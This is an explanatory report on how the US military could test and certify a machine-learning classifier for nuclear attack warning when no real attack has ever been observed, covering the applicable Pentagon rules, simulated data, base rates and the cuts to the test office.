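# Testing machine learning that must detect events never observed: military test and evaluation and nuclear attack warning

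## What attack-warning software does and what has never been observed

Nuclear attack warning means detecting missiles in flight, judging whether they are an attack, and telling a country's leaders while they can still act. The United States built its first warning radars in the 1950s to detect Soviet bombers, and put infrared satellites into service in the early 1970s. Computers have long done much of the sorting between detection and the report to leaders. Machine learning is a newer prospect. It derives its rules from example data, while older programs follow rules that an engineer wrote.

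Armed forces decide whether equipment is fit for use through test and evaluation (T&E), in which they try it under conditions as close as possible to real use and judge the results. Missile-warning software is hard to test this way because no country with a warning network has ever come under nuclear missile attack. Engineers therefore have no recordings of a real attack with which to train or test the software. Whoever certifies such a system has to infer from other events how it would perform in an attack.

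### The warning chain

The American warning chain is the best documented. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored 2011 manual from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the country's nuclear forces. ("NUDET" means nuclear detonation.) Newer procedures may have replaced parts of the manual, though Hayes judges that the basic design still holds.

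When a missile leaves its silo, an infrared satellite detects the heat of its exhaust against the cooler Earth within moments. The main American satellites for this belong to the Space-Based Infrared System. According to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, they can scan wide areas and also watch a smaller area closely. After a few minutes the engines burn out and the plume disappears. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and England then pick up the missile or its warheads as they rise above the horizon, and measure where they are heading.

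Software on the ground combines the two kinds of report. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the principle behind this step as "dual phenomenology", meaning that the assessment draws on two independent sources that use different physics, usually infrared and radar. For example, sunlight glinting off a cloud may cause a false detection in an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo.

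STRATCOM divides the work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means using the launch's location and heading to work out whether it threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means passing the result to the command centres. According to the manual, each of these jobs produces some mistaken reports, at a rate that operators can adjust but never reduce to zero.

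The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches the skies over North America, then judges whether the continent is under attack. If the commander judges that it is, the assessment goes to the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. *Defensive Watch*, a Cold War account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how crews assessed a launch. The director on duty called sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon opened a conference line to the other command posts, and then told everyone on the line whether the launch was a threat. Crews did this routinely for foreign launches.

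### How a classifier learns

The simplest warning program follows a written rule, such as reporting a launch if a hot source lasts longer than a set time and moves faster than a set speed. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe today's missile-warning systems as rule-based in this sense, with human operators checking the output. They add that planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred software whose logic they can follow and predict.

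A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from examples how to sort cases into categories, rather than following a rule someone wrote. Engineers collect these examples, called training data, each consisting of a set of measurements and a label giving the right answer. The program, or model, starts with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set more or less at random. A computer feeds in an example, compares the model's answer with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many passes, the answers mostly match the labels. A model can memorise its training examples and still fail on new ones, so engineers hold back other examples, called test data, to test it after training. A good score on the test data is evidence that the model will do well on future cases that resemble those data, but it provides little evidence about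 other cases.

A hypothetical attack-warning classifier uses data from satellites and radars. The satellites supply the time, place and heading of each launch and the brightness of its plume second by second. The radars supply the number of objects, their speeds and where they would land. Every few seconds the classifier estimates the probability that a missile attack is under way. If the estimate passes a set threshold, an alarm sounds on the officers' consoles. The classifier does not recommend a response or control any weapon. Its "no attack" examples can come from decades of sensor records, but its "attack" examples have to come from simulation or from real events that stand in for an attack.

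The choice of threshold matters as much as the model. If S is the classifier's output and t the threshold, then

- detection probability = P(S ≥ t, given an attack)
- false-alarm rate = (harmless events per year) × P(S ≥ t, given a harmless event)

Raising the threshold t lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. In a hypothetical test on 200 simulated attacks and 10,000 harmless events, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 detects 198 attacks but raises 50 false alarms. At 0.9, it raises one false alarm but misses 20 attacks. If the scores for attacks and harmless events overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

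Commanders already make this choice differently for different missions. Hayes reports that for short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, they follow a doctrine of "assured" warning, accepting more false reports to get warnings as fast as possible. A false report there may send soldiers to a shelter for no reason. For strategic warning, which can lead to a decision about nuclear weapons, STRATCOM asks for information that is both fast and "unambiguous". Hayes thinks this demand is often unrealistic, since real information usually arrives degraded.

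On a quiet shift, crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado see between six and 20 missiles, a figure that Hayes takes from an online video. With two or three shifts a day, that comes to between 4,000 and 22,000 harmless events a year, or roughly 10,000. At the stricter threshold above, the invented classifier errs on one harmless event in 10,000, so it would raise about one false alarm a year. How much an officer should believe an alarm depends on the base rate, which is the probability of an attack before the system reported anything. If the chance of an attack in a given year were one in 100, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

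Hayes notes that combatants in recent regional wars may fire hundreds of missiles in a day. Three hundred a day for a month would add 9,000 events and raise the expected number of false alarms that month about twelvefold, to nearly one. This estimate assumes that the classifier errs no more often on wartime launches than on peacetime ones, and there is no good reason to assume this.

This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data on which engineers trained or tested a model and the data it receives in use. Mishra and Reiner point out that narrow AI tools often need retraining when their environment changes. In missile warning, the environment changes even without enemy action. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the US Space Force has retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, the 1970s-era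 constellation, and is preparing to field a new set. A model trained on images from the old sensors would receive different images from the new ones. An adversary can deliberately cause a much larger shift with a new missile or an unfamiliar flight path. A real attack would also be a shift for any model trained and tested only on simulated attacks.

### The words testers use

Several everyday words have narrow meanings in military testing. The Department of Defense's central instruction on the subject, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), defines most of them.

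Verification means checking that engineers built something to its specification. Validation means checking that it matches the real world well enough for its purpose. The Pentagon applies both words mainly to models and simulations, and a simulation can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, programmers may give a simulated missile plume exactly the brightness in the specification, but the real plume may be dimmer. Accreditation is the official decision that a simulation may be used for a stated purpose. A responsible person makes that decision based on the other two checks, and can accredit a simulation for one use but refuse it for another.

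Developmental testing takes place while engineers are building the system, to find faults and check whether the parts meet their specifications. For the classifier, this could mean replaying ten years of recorded launches through it in a laboratory. For operational testing, the department wants the system as the forces will field it, "under realistic combat conditions and using typical military users". For the classifier, that means an ordinary crew on an ordinary night shift, with live data, other duties and ringing telephones. The test should include the crew because people can also make mistakes that matter. An officer may trust the classifier's number too much, for example, or have learned to ignore it.

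Live-fire testing is the most misleading of these terms because people ordinarily use it for any trial with real weapons, while in US law it means testing how well a system survives attack or how lethal it is. When the classifier's sensors record a missile launch, the launch is a live event and produces what the department calls live data, meaning any data from physical systems, but it is not a live-fire test in the legal sense.

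### What the sensors have recorded

Warning networks have recorded many events. STRATCOM uses the term "missile event" for any warning of a ballistic missile, an anti-aircraft or anti-missile interceptor, a space launch or an object re-entering the atmosphere. Its heat sensors also respond to jet afterburners. Testers can use many of these as substitute events, which are real occurrences that take the place of a nuclear missile attack, since none has ever happened.

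| Event | What it offers | How it differs from a nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| Space launches and re-entries | Frequent, real plumes and tracks | Rockets head for orbit, often on a published schedule |
| Missile tests | Real long-range missiles, sometimes of the types an attacker would use | Few at a time, usually towards a test range |
| Regional missile salvos | Many hostile missiles in a short time | Conventional warheads, mostly shorter ranges |
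| Atmospheric nuclear tests of the past | Real nuclear detonations | No attacking missiles |
| False alarms | Real sensors, software and crews under strain | Nothing was on its way |
| Nuclear missile attack on a state with a warning network | No observation exists | – |

Missile salvos are the nearest thing to large-scale data. Hayes lists the missile exchanges of the Iran-Iraq war, the war in Ukraine, the fighting between Iran and Israel in June 2025 and the US-Iran war of 2026. Past false alarms, some caused by technical failures, provide examples of warnings without an attack. Outsiders cannot tell how extensive the full record is, because the government publishes no current figures on how many events the system detects and dismisses each day.

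The only nuclear attacks in history, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, produced no missile-warning data, because aircraft dropped both bombs and no missile-warning network existed yet.

Nobody knows what a nuclear attack would look like on the screens. The attacker's plan is secret, including how many missiles would fly, from where and in what order, and the attack might be designed to look like something else. The sensors might not be working either. The Congressional Research Service notes US intelligence assessments that Russia and China are developing weapons that could disrupt or destroy American satellites, and an attacker might well use such weapons first. The classifier would then have to work from partial data of a kind its training set may never have included.

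Only part of the warning task lacks real examples. Testers have thousands of them for the question of whether a hot spot is a missile launch, so they can measure a classifier's accuracy on it in the ordinary way. But there is no real positive example for judging whether a set of launches amounts to a nuclear attack. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, similarly distinguishes detecting launches, which AI may do well, from judging whether one is a genuine threat, which takes political and military context that the software may lack. A manufacturer could truthfully report 99.9% accuracy on launches, and a buyer could easily mistake that for accuracy on attacks.

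### What nuclear states say about machine learning in warning

The public record on present use is thin and almost entirely American. Apart from the rule-based systems, Mishra and Reiner list among uses of machine learning a NORAD tool called Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture so that operators can assess threats faster. Nothing in their account suggests that Pathfinder decides whether an attack is under way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* says AI is used in "some components" of nuclear command, control and communications, a field that includes early warning and much else.

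Plans are easier to document. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate that the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review had not mentioned AI directly. Closer to the sensors, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks for the Space Force. According to Agahi, the software judges how likely it is that a tracked object is a missile from how fast and how high it is flying and what shape it has. This helps answer whether a missile has been launched, a question for which real examples exist.

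The most detailed plan is the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), a call for proposals from the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, with a deadline of 24 September 2026. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presented it as a search for AI that can reduce confusion in missile defence. The office wants software that combines radar, satellite imagery, video and classified reports, and that shows new data within five seconds of arrival, ideally two. Alerts must carry confidence scores, and may go to an analyst, a supervised process or a fully automated one. Bidders must also document their training and test data and how they produced them, which a certifier would ask for first. These are requirements, and a finished product may look quite different. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's purchasing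 arm, also wants AI, but for tracking missiles and shooting them down.

American officials promise that under these plans a human will stay "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. That promise doesn't specify how accurate the software must be, and an officer with only minutes to act may have little to go on besides the software's output.

Much other writing on the subject is conjecture. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, infer from official hints that warning systems will use AI to combine sensor data and reduce false positives, and say that this is an assumption. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* reports scholars' expectations that AI could improve early warning. Agahi suggests that software could compare a suspected launch with a library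 of known infrared signatures. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) makes the stronger claim that AI is being integrated into nuclear systems without adequate safeguards. That is a campaign group's judgement about nuclear systems in general, and it doesn't establish that any state has a learned classifier in its warning chain.

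SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, counts nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found limited clarity on national positions, even as AI enters nuclear-related systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, summarised a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers worry that American AI could locate China's missiles and help destroy them. These fears are not evidence of what software China's own warning officers use.

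## Which rules apply and what they require

Two Pentagon documents matter most for certifying an attack-warning classifier in the United States. Manual 5000.101 explains how to run operational tests of AI-enabled systems. It applies to the classifier, but its rules on test data are hard to follow for an event that has never happened. Directive 3000.09, which is better known, sets policy for weapons that can find or attack targets with some independence from their operators. It probably doesn't apply to software that only informs people.

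### Which systems Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense first issued its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2012 and published the latest version in 2023. The department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find and track potential targets. The directive bans neither. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters that the 2023 text was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense.

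Paragraph 1.1.b excludes several things from the directive, including cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, and autonomous or semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems". The hypothetical classifier controls no weapon, so on a plain reading it is excluded. That reading fits the directive's purpose, which is to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack. A false alarm uses no force itself, even if it leads a president to order a major attack. A lawyer could still argue that the directive applies, because the department's dictionary defines a weapon system to include related equipment and personnel, and nuclear forces depend on warning.

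Connecting the classifier to a weapon would bring it under the directive. Suppose engineers linked it to a battery of interceptors, which are missiles that shoot down other missiles. If the software pointed out incoming warheads and an operator chose which ones to shoot at, the combination would be a semi-autonomous weapon system, because the department's definition includes "cuing potential targets to operators". The directive's testing rules would then apply. If the battery could fire without waiting for an operator's choice, the combination would be an autonomous weapon system and might also need approval from senior officials. A link to nuclear weapons would be subject to separate limits on AI in nuclear decisions. Because the applicable rules can change while the classifier's code and error rates stay the same, a certifier should list every system that receives the output and check again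 which rules apply whenever the list changes.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, it would be harder to leave out software that interprets the sensor data. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update but complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

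### "Sufficient confidence" and the testing rules

A certifier may want to use the directive's standard even for a system the directive does not cover. The standard requires testing, together with training and doctrine, to give "sufficient confidence" in three things. First, the system must work as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. Second, it must keep its attacks within the time and area that commanders intended, and stop or ask an operator if it cannot. Third, it must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure.

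The Department of Defense does not express these requirements as percentages. To minimise failure means to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level. Senior reviewers must also look for testing that is consistent with the potential consequences of an error. By that standard, an attack-warning classifier needs some of the strongest evidence of any military software, because few errors could do more harm than a false or missed nuclear warning. The evidence its testers have on attacks is among the weakest, and the directive has no provision for this situation, so the officials who sign off on the system must decide what is sufficient.

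The definition of failure covers human error, decoys, spoofing (false signals that an enemy sends to deceive a sensor), cyber-attack and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Under this definition, a manufacturer could not excuse a missed attack by saying that the enemy had blinded a satellite first.

Section 3 of the directive sets out the tasks needed to meet the standard for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, whichever purchasing route it takes and whether or not the Pentagon's central test office oversees it. Testers verify and validate the hardware and software, run developmental and operational tests, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. They repeatedly test resistance to cyber-attack. After the first operational test, they keep collecting data and retest the system when engineers change it, to check that no change has weakened a critical safety feature.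 Someone must also watch for changes in the system's surroundings that call for new tests. For the classifier, replacing old warning satellites with new ones would be an easily spotted change of this kind.

Another task is less suited to attack warning. Testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram an AI system's algorithms on new input data, so that they can correct faults after the system enters service. But engineers can only correct faults that somebody notices. The crew sees a false alarm, and engineers can add it to the training data, but a blind spot for real attacks goes unnoticed in peacetime.

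### Senior reviews, exemptions and the waiver

Autonomous weapons normally need two approvals in addition to testing. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design and check that plans for testing exist. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in the group. The three officials then check that tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions", and that engineers have shown they can reprogram the system fast enough. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. The weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, its targets or the expected countermeasures later change substantially.

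Several groups of weapons skip these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised systems that defend staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by shooting at equipment such as missiles in a sudden or massed attack
- operator-supervised systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles in the same way
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

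The exemption for bases matters most here. An interceptor battery guarding an air base could fire based on the classifier's output, with an operator able to stop it, and no senior official would have to review the arrangement. It is much less clear whether defending a whole country would count as defending an installation. The exemptions cover only the reviews, so the testing in Section 3 would still be compulsory.

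The deputy secretary of defense may waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The waiver covers the paragraph that requires the reviews and Section 4, which contains the review procedure, but it does not mention Section 3, which contains the testing requirements. A weapon could therefore enter service quickly without senior officials having looked at its test results, but its makers would still have to test it.

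### Manual 5000.101 and its four datasets

The Department of Defense issued Manual 5000.101 in December 2024. It covers any "AI-enabled system", which can be software or a data system as well as a weapon, and gives the missile defence system as an example. It would also cover a stand-alone warning classifier acquired through the Pentagon's usual purchasing routes.

The manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, as the hypothetical classifier does. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The department promised to add them when test procedures mature. The gap could matter for warning if, for example, a bidder for the Defense Innovation Unit's planned threat-identification tool used a large language model to read classified reports. The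 manual would have no procedure for testing the model, although its output might appear on the same screen as the classifier's.

The manual also says that live-fire testing of AI must include attempts to corrupt the training data, deceive the model with misleading inputs and extract information from it. As the Pentagon uses the term, a classifier could therefore undergo a live-fire test even though it is software.

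The central requirement is a plan for four datasets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who uses it | Possible contents for the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Sets the model's parameters | Developers, with access for testers | Recorded launches, simulated attacks |
| Validation | Checks learning and tunes the settings of the training process | Developers, with access for testers | Further examples from the same sources |
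| Test | Measures what the finished model can and cannot do | Developers and testers | Often further examples from the same sources |
| Independent test | Measures performance in operational use | Testers only | Launches that developers have never seen, attacks from planning scenarios |

("Validation" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in military testing.)

Testers judge the model on the independent test set, which developers never see and which must not share any examples with the other three sets. It must contain both familiar and unfamiliar cases, allow for faulty or spurious inputs, and build on existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for defence planning. The manual lets testers use real data, synthetic data (computer-generated examples) or both. Without permission to use synthetic data, nobody could test a classifier on nuclear attacks.

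The rule on independence has a weakness, though, because it deals with individual examples. Suppose developers generate 10,000 simulated attacks for their three datasets, and testers then use the same simulator to generate another 2,000. No example appears twice and the developers have seen none of the new ones, so the testers have followed the rule. But if the simulator makes missile plumes too bright, they are too bright in all 12,000 cases, and a model that relies on brightness will pass. To avoid this, testers would need a second simulator, built by other people on different assumptions, but the manual doesn't require one.

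### What "operationally representative" can mean

The first three datasets "should" be operationally representative, and the independent test set "will" be. For harmless events, this means the right mix of space launches, missile tests, sun glints and jet engines, which testers can check against years of recordings.

No recording of a real attack exists to compare the dataset with, but testers can check its parts. They can see whether a simulated missile burns like the real type did on its test flights, and whether the simulated noise and gaps match those of the real sensors. They can also make sure the data reach the consoles in the usual format and at the usual speed. But the number of missiles, their timing and their targets have to come from planning scenarios, so at best the dataset represents what American planners expect an adversary to do.

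The manual's suggestions for judging whether a test is adequate run into the same difficulty. One is to measure how much the test data differ from the training data, which testers can do for attacks because they have both datasets. Another is to measure how closely the test data match the operational environment, which nobody can do for attacks because there are no data from a real one. The first measure proves little, since test data can differ greatly from the training data and still look nothing like an attack, but testers may be tempted to report it because they can calculate it.

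Test plans must also include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is the share of actual attacks that the model detects, so it is the detection probability under another name. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. In the earlier hypothetical test, with 200 simulated attacks and 10,000 harmless events, the stricter threshold produced 180 correct alarms and one false one. That gives

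- recall = 180 ÷ 200 = 90%
- precision = 180 ÷ 181 = 99.4%

Yet in service, under the earlier assumptions, fewer than one in 100 of the same classifier's alarms would be real. Both precision figures are correct. They differ because the testers included one attack for every 50 harmless events, and real attacks are far rarer than that. An officer who read only "precision 99.4%" on a certificate would trust the alarm much too readily.

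### Simulation for "infrequent and dangerous conditions"

The manual requires test plans to include simulation for, among other things, operational testing of "infrequent and dangerous conditions". "Infrequent" doesn't quite describe a nuclear attack. Engineers can check a simulation of a rare event, such as a satellite failing during a missile salvo, against the few real cases, but they have no real case to use for a nuclear attack.

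This matters because the manual treats simulation as a complement to live data and requires that it be verified, validated and accredited. Testers can verify a simulated attack against its specification but cannot validate it as a whole. An accrediting official could still approve it for limited uses, such as showing how one known missile type looks to one satellite, and refuse it as evidence of how often the classifier would detect an attack of unknown design. That would follow the rules but leave the detection rate for such an attack unknown.

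Many of the manual's other demands work as well for attack warning as for other systems. Programme managers must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Test plans must state which data are real and which are synthetic. Short documents called data cards and model cards must record where the data came from and what the model's limits are. Testers must also find out whether users can interpret what the system is doing, including when it leaves the conditions in which its makers expect it to perform. A real attack might well push the classifier outside those conditions, so testing whether an ordinary crew would notice may be more useful than running another thousand simulated attacks.

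A programme that cannot meet a requirement can ask for an exception. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides these requests for systems on the Pentagon's central oversight list. If the programme stated in its request that no attack data exist and described what testers had used instead, later readers would learn more than they would from a claim that the simulated attacks were representative.

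In September 2025, the Pentagon added a guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems. Guidebooks are only advisory, so a certifier could borrow its methods but could not cite it as a rule the classifier had met. The term "autonomous system" also fits the classifier poorly, because the manual reserves it for systems with authority to make decisions without human intervention.

### A revision that is overdue

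The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No replacement had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to work from, though the Pentagon may have finished a new version without releasing it.

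The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October. The director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, must submit them to White House officials. The methods will be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them. A separate plan for computing resources, due within 90 days, should include a test range for national security AI if Congress provides the money. A range could give testers shared equipment and scenarios, but not records of a real attack.

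The memorandum also ordered officials to write a policy within 90 days on AI in "national security systems", a legal category that includes computer systems for military command and control. This policy may matter more for a warning classifier than the new directive, because it could cover the classifier without anyone having to decide whether it is a weapon. The White House defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the new test methods adopt that definition, a classifier that performs well only on the attacks its designers imagined would not qualify as robust.

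Reactions to the memorandum were split. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed it as a modernisation of defence institutions. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. In questions published by his office, Senator Gallego asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, how the new version of the directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the department had studied adversaries who might deliberately cause incidents with autonomous weapons. An adversary might likewise try to provoke a false alarm in a warning system.

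Meanwhile the Pentagon has continued to pursue new uses of autonomy. In early October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a memo two months later set deadlines for organising it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). In an October report by a congressional watchdog, officials said that AI projects do not always closely follow the department's existing guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

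### The test office and the argument over speed

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The director answers to both the defence secretary and Congress. For programmes on the oversight list, the office approves operational test plans and gives its own judgement of the results.

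On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reported that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, then rose to 45. Many of the original posts were vacant. Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* reported a staff of 94 before the order, including 12 from the military, and a planned staff of 46. The order therefore cut about three quarters of the authorised civilian posts, but about half of the people at work.

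GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff who assess individual programmes told the auditors they had received more work, or work outside their expertise. In the area for space and strategic warfare, which would probably handle missile warning, GAO counted 14 civilian posts before the order, three just after it and nine in January 2026. Defense News noted that the office also abolished a directorate that covered space and missile defence and another that covered emerging technologies.

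The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged with others or ended, so staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. A bigger concern for a warning classifier is the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and new equipment. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 such projects. Staff warned the auditors that the armed services might use fast routes to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The Pentagon could well buy a classifier as a rapid prototype, and the central office might then never examine it.

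Hegseth argues that slow purchasing is also dangerous, because forces have to make do with old equipment in the meantime. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. He also described some of the test office's functions as redundant. The June memorandum made a similar argument about AI, blaming earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" while competitors pressed on. Critics of the cuts accept that testing needs reform too. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that most of the Pentagon's test policies did not reflect good practices such as involving testers early, and concluded that the Pentagon should update its policies to support modernisation.

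The critics reply that shortfalls testers miss will turn up in combat. In a letter of 12 August, members of both armed services committees urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They also objected that the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July, which leaves outsiders with less information for judging a certificate. So far the evidence of harm is indirect. The auditors found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify any that had.

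In attack warning, the case for fielding software quickly is good when the software's job is to discard false missile tracks. If it does this better than the old software, delay leaves crews with more false reports than necessary, and its mistakes on ordinary launches would show up quickly in use. The case is much weaker for software that judges whether launches amount to an attack, because peacetime use would not show that it would miss one. Independent scrutiny before fielding is the main chance to find such a fault, and the office that provides it has lost much of its staff.

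Congress has tried to protect the office. Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The Pentagon also had to give Congress a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, and by May 2026 it had missed the deadline. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a Senate panel had approved new AI rules after the June memorandum. The panel's approval does not make them law, so a certifier cannot yet rely on them.

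## Stating the detection claim and counting the trials it needs

Nobody can test the statement that a classifier "detects a nuclear attack", because it leaves out which attacks, how quickly and how often. A testable claim about the hypothetical classifier might be that this version of the software reports an attack within three minutes of the first launch at least 99% of the time when at least 20 long-range missiles are flying towards the United States and all the sensors are working. The certifier must also state the alarm threshold.

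This claim does not cover an attack with five missiles or one that begins with the destruction of a satellite, so a classifier could meet the claim and still miss both. A broader claim would be more useful to a commander, but testers would have to try the system against a wider range of attacks.

### Five parts of the claim

To report an attack correctly, the warning system has to get five things right.

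| Part of the claim | Real data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is seen | Many recorded launches, in peace and war | New missile types, launches after an attack on the sensors |
| The track is right | Test flights, combat missiles | Many long-range tracks at once |
| The missiles are counted | Regional salvos | Large salvos of intercontinental missiles |
| The origin and target are right | Test flights, impact points in regional wars | Long-range missiles aimed at the country itself |
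| The whole is judged an attack | Harmless launches, conventional attacks | Any nuclear missile attack |

Some of the evidence that satellites can detect launches comes from combat. In January 2020, the main American warning satellites detected more than a dozen Iranian missiles fired at US personnel in Iraq, according to CSIS. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System* reports that they and the older satellites also warned US and Israeli forces of Iran's strikes in April and October 2024. The newer satellites send the ground both unprocessed data and the events they have detected themselves, according to a U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet. If the Space Force has kept the unprocessed data from these attacks, testers could run a new classifier on them.

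According to an article on the website Weapons and Warfare, the satellites detected more than 1,000 missile and space launches in 2020. (That is well below the yearly range implied by Buckley's shifts, perhaps because the two figures cover different things.) However, to turn such a count into a detection rate, testers also need to know which launches the satellites missed, which means compiling a list of launches from radar, launch notices and intelligence. Old launches may also be a poor guide to new ones. Colonel Brian Denaro of the Space Force told reporters that newer missiles are "dimmer" and "faster burning", and therefore harder to see, according to CBS News' *Space Force early warning satellite launched into orbit atop ULA Atlas 5 rocket*.

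Every new tracking sensor starts with no trials. In April 2024 the Space Development Agency's first tracking satellites were already collecting and sending data, but none had yet been in the right position during a missile launch (Albon, 2024, *Space Development Agency satellites poised to track first missile test*). Two months later, Missile Defense Agency satellites tracked their first hypersonic test flight (Albon, 2024, *Missile Defense Agency satellites track first hypersonic launch*). One success supports only a very weak claim about how often the satellites would succeed.

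To test whether a system counts missiles and works out their targets correctly, testers also need to know the true number and targets. The owner of a test missile knows where it was aimed. After a regional war, testers may have to reconstruct the number of missiles from wreckage, impact points and the attacker's statements, and some of the resulting labels will be wrong.

### Why good scores on the parts do not multiply

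If the system gets each of the five parts right in 99% of tests, multiplying the scores gives 0.99⁵, or 95%, for the whole. This result is valid only if the scores hold during an attack and the parts fail independently of one another. Both conditions are necessary even though much of the evidence for the first four parts comes from real events.

A single cause can break both conditions. Suppose that in half of all possible attacks the enemy first blinds some of the satellites, and each part then succeeds only 60% of the time. The whole chain succeeds in 0.6⁵, or 8%, of those attacks. Averaged over all attacks, the detection probability is about 51%, far below the 95% estimated from the tests. The method would be wrong even with the true average for each part, 79.5%. Multiplying five of those averages gives 32%, which is too low because the failures cluster in the same attacks.

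Assuming that backup systems fail independently can understate the risk that they fail together. If infrared and radar sensors each miss 1% of nuclear attacks for unrelated reasons, both miss the same attack once in 10,000. If a cyber-attack disables both sensors during one nuclear attack in 200, they fail together at least 50 times as often. The sensors rely on different physics, but they may share a power supply, a communications link or software.

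Software engineers have studied this problem in systems where separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote on the answer. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together in a given hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

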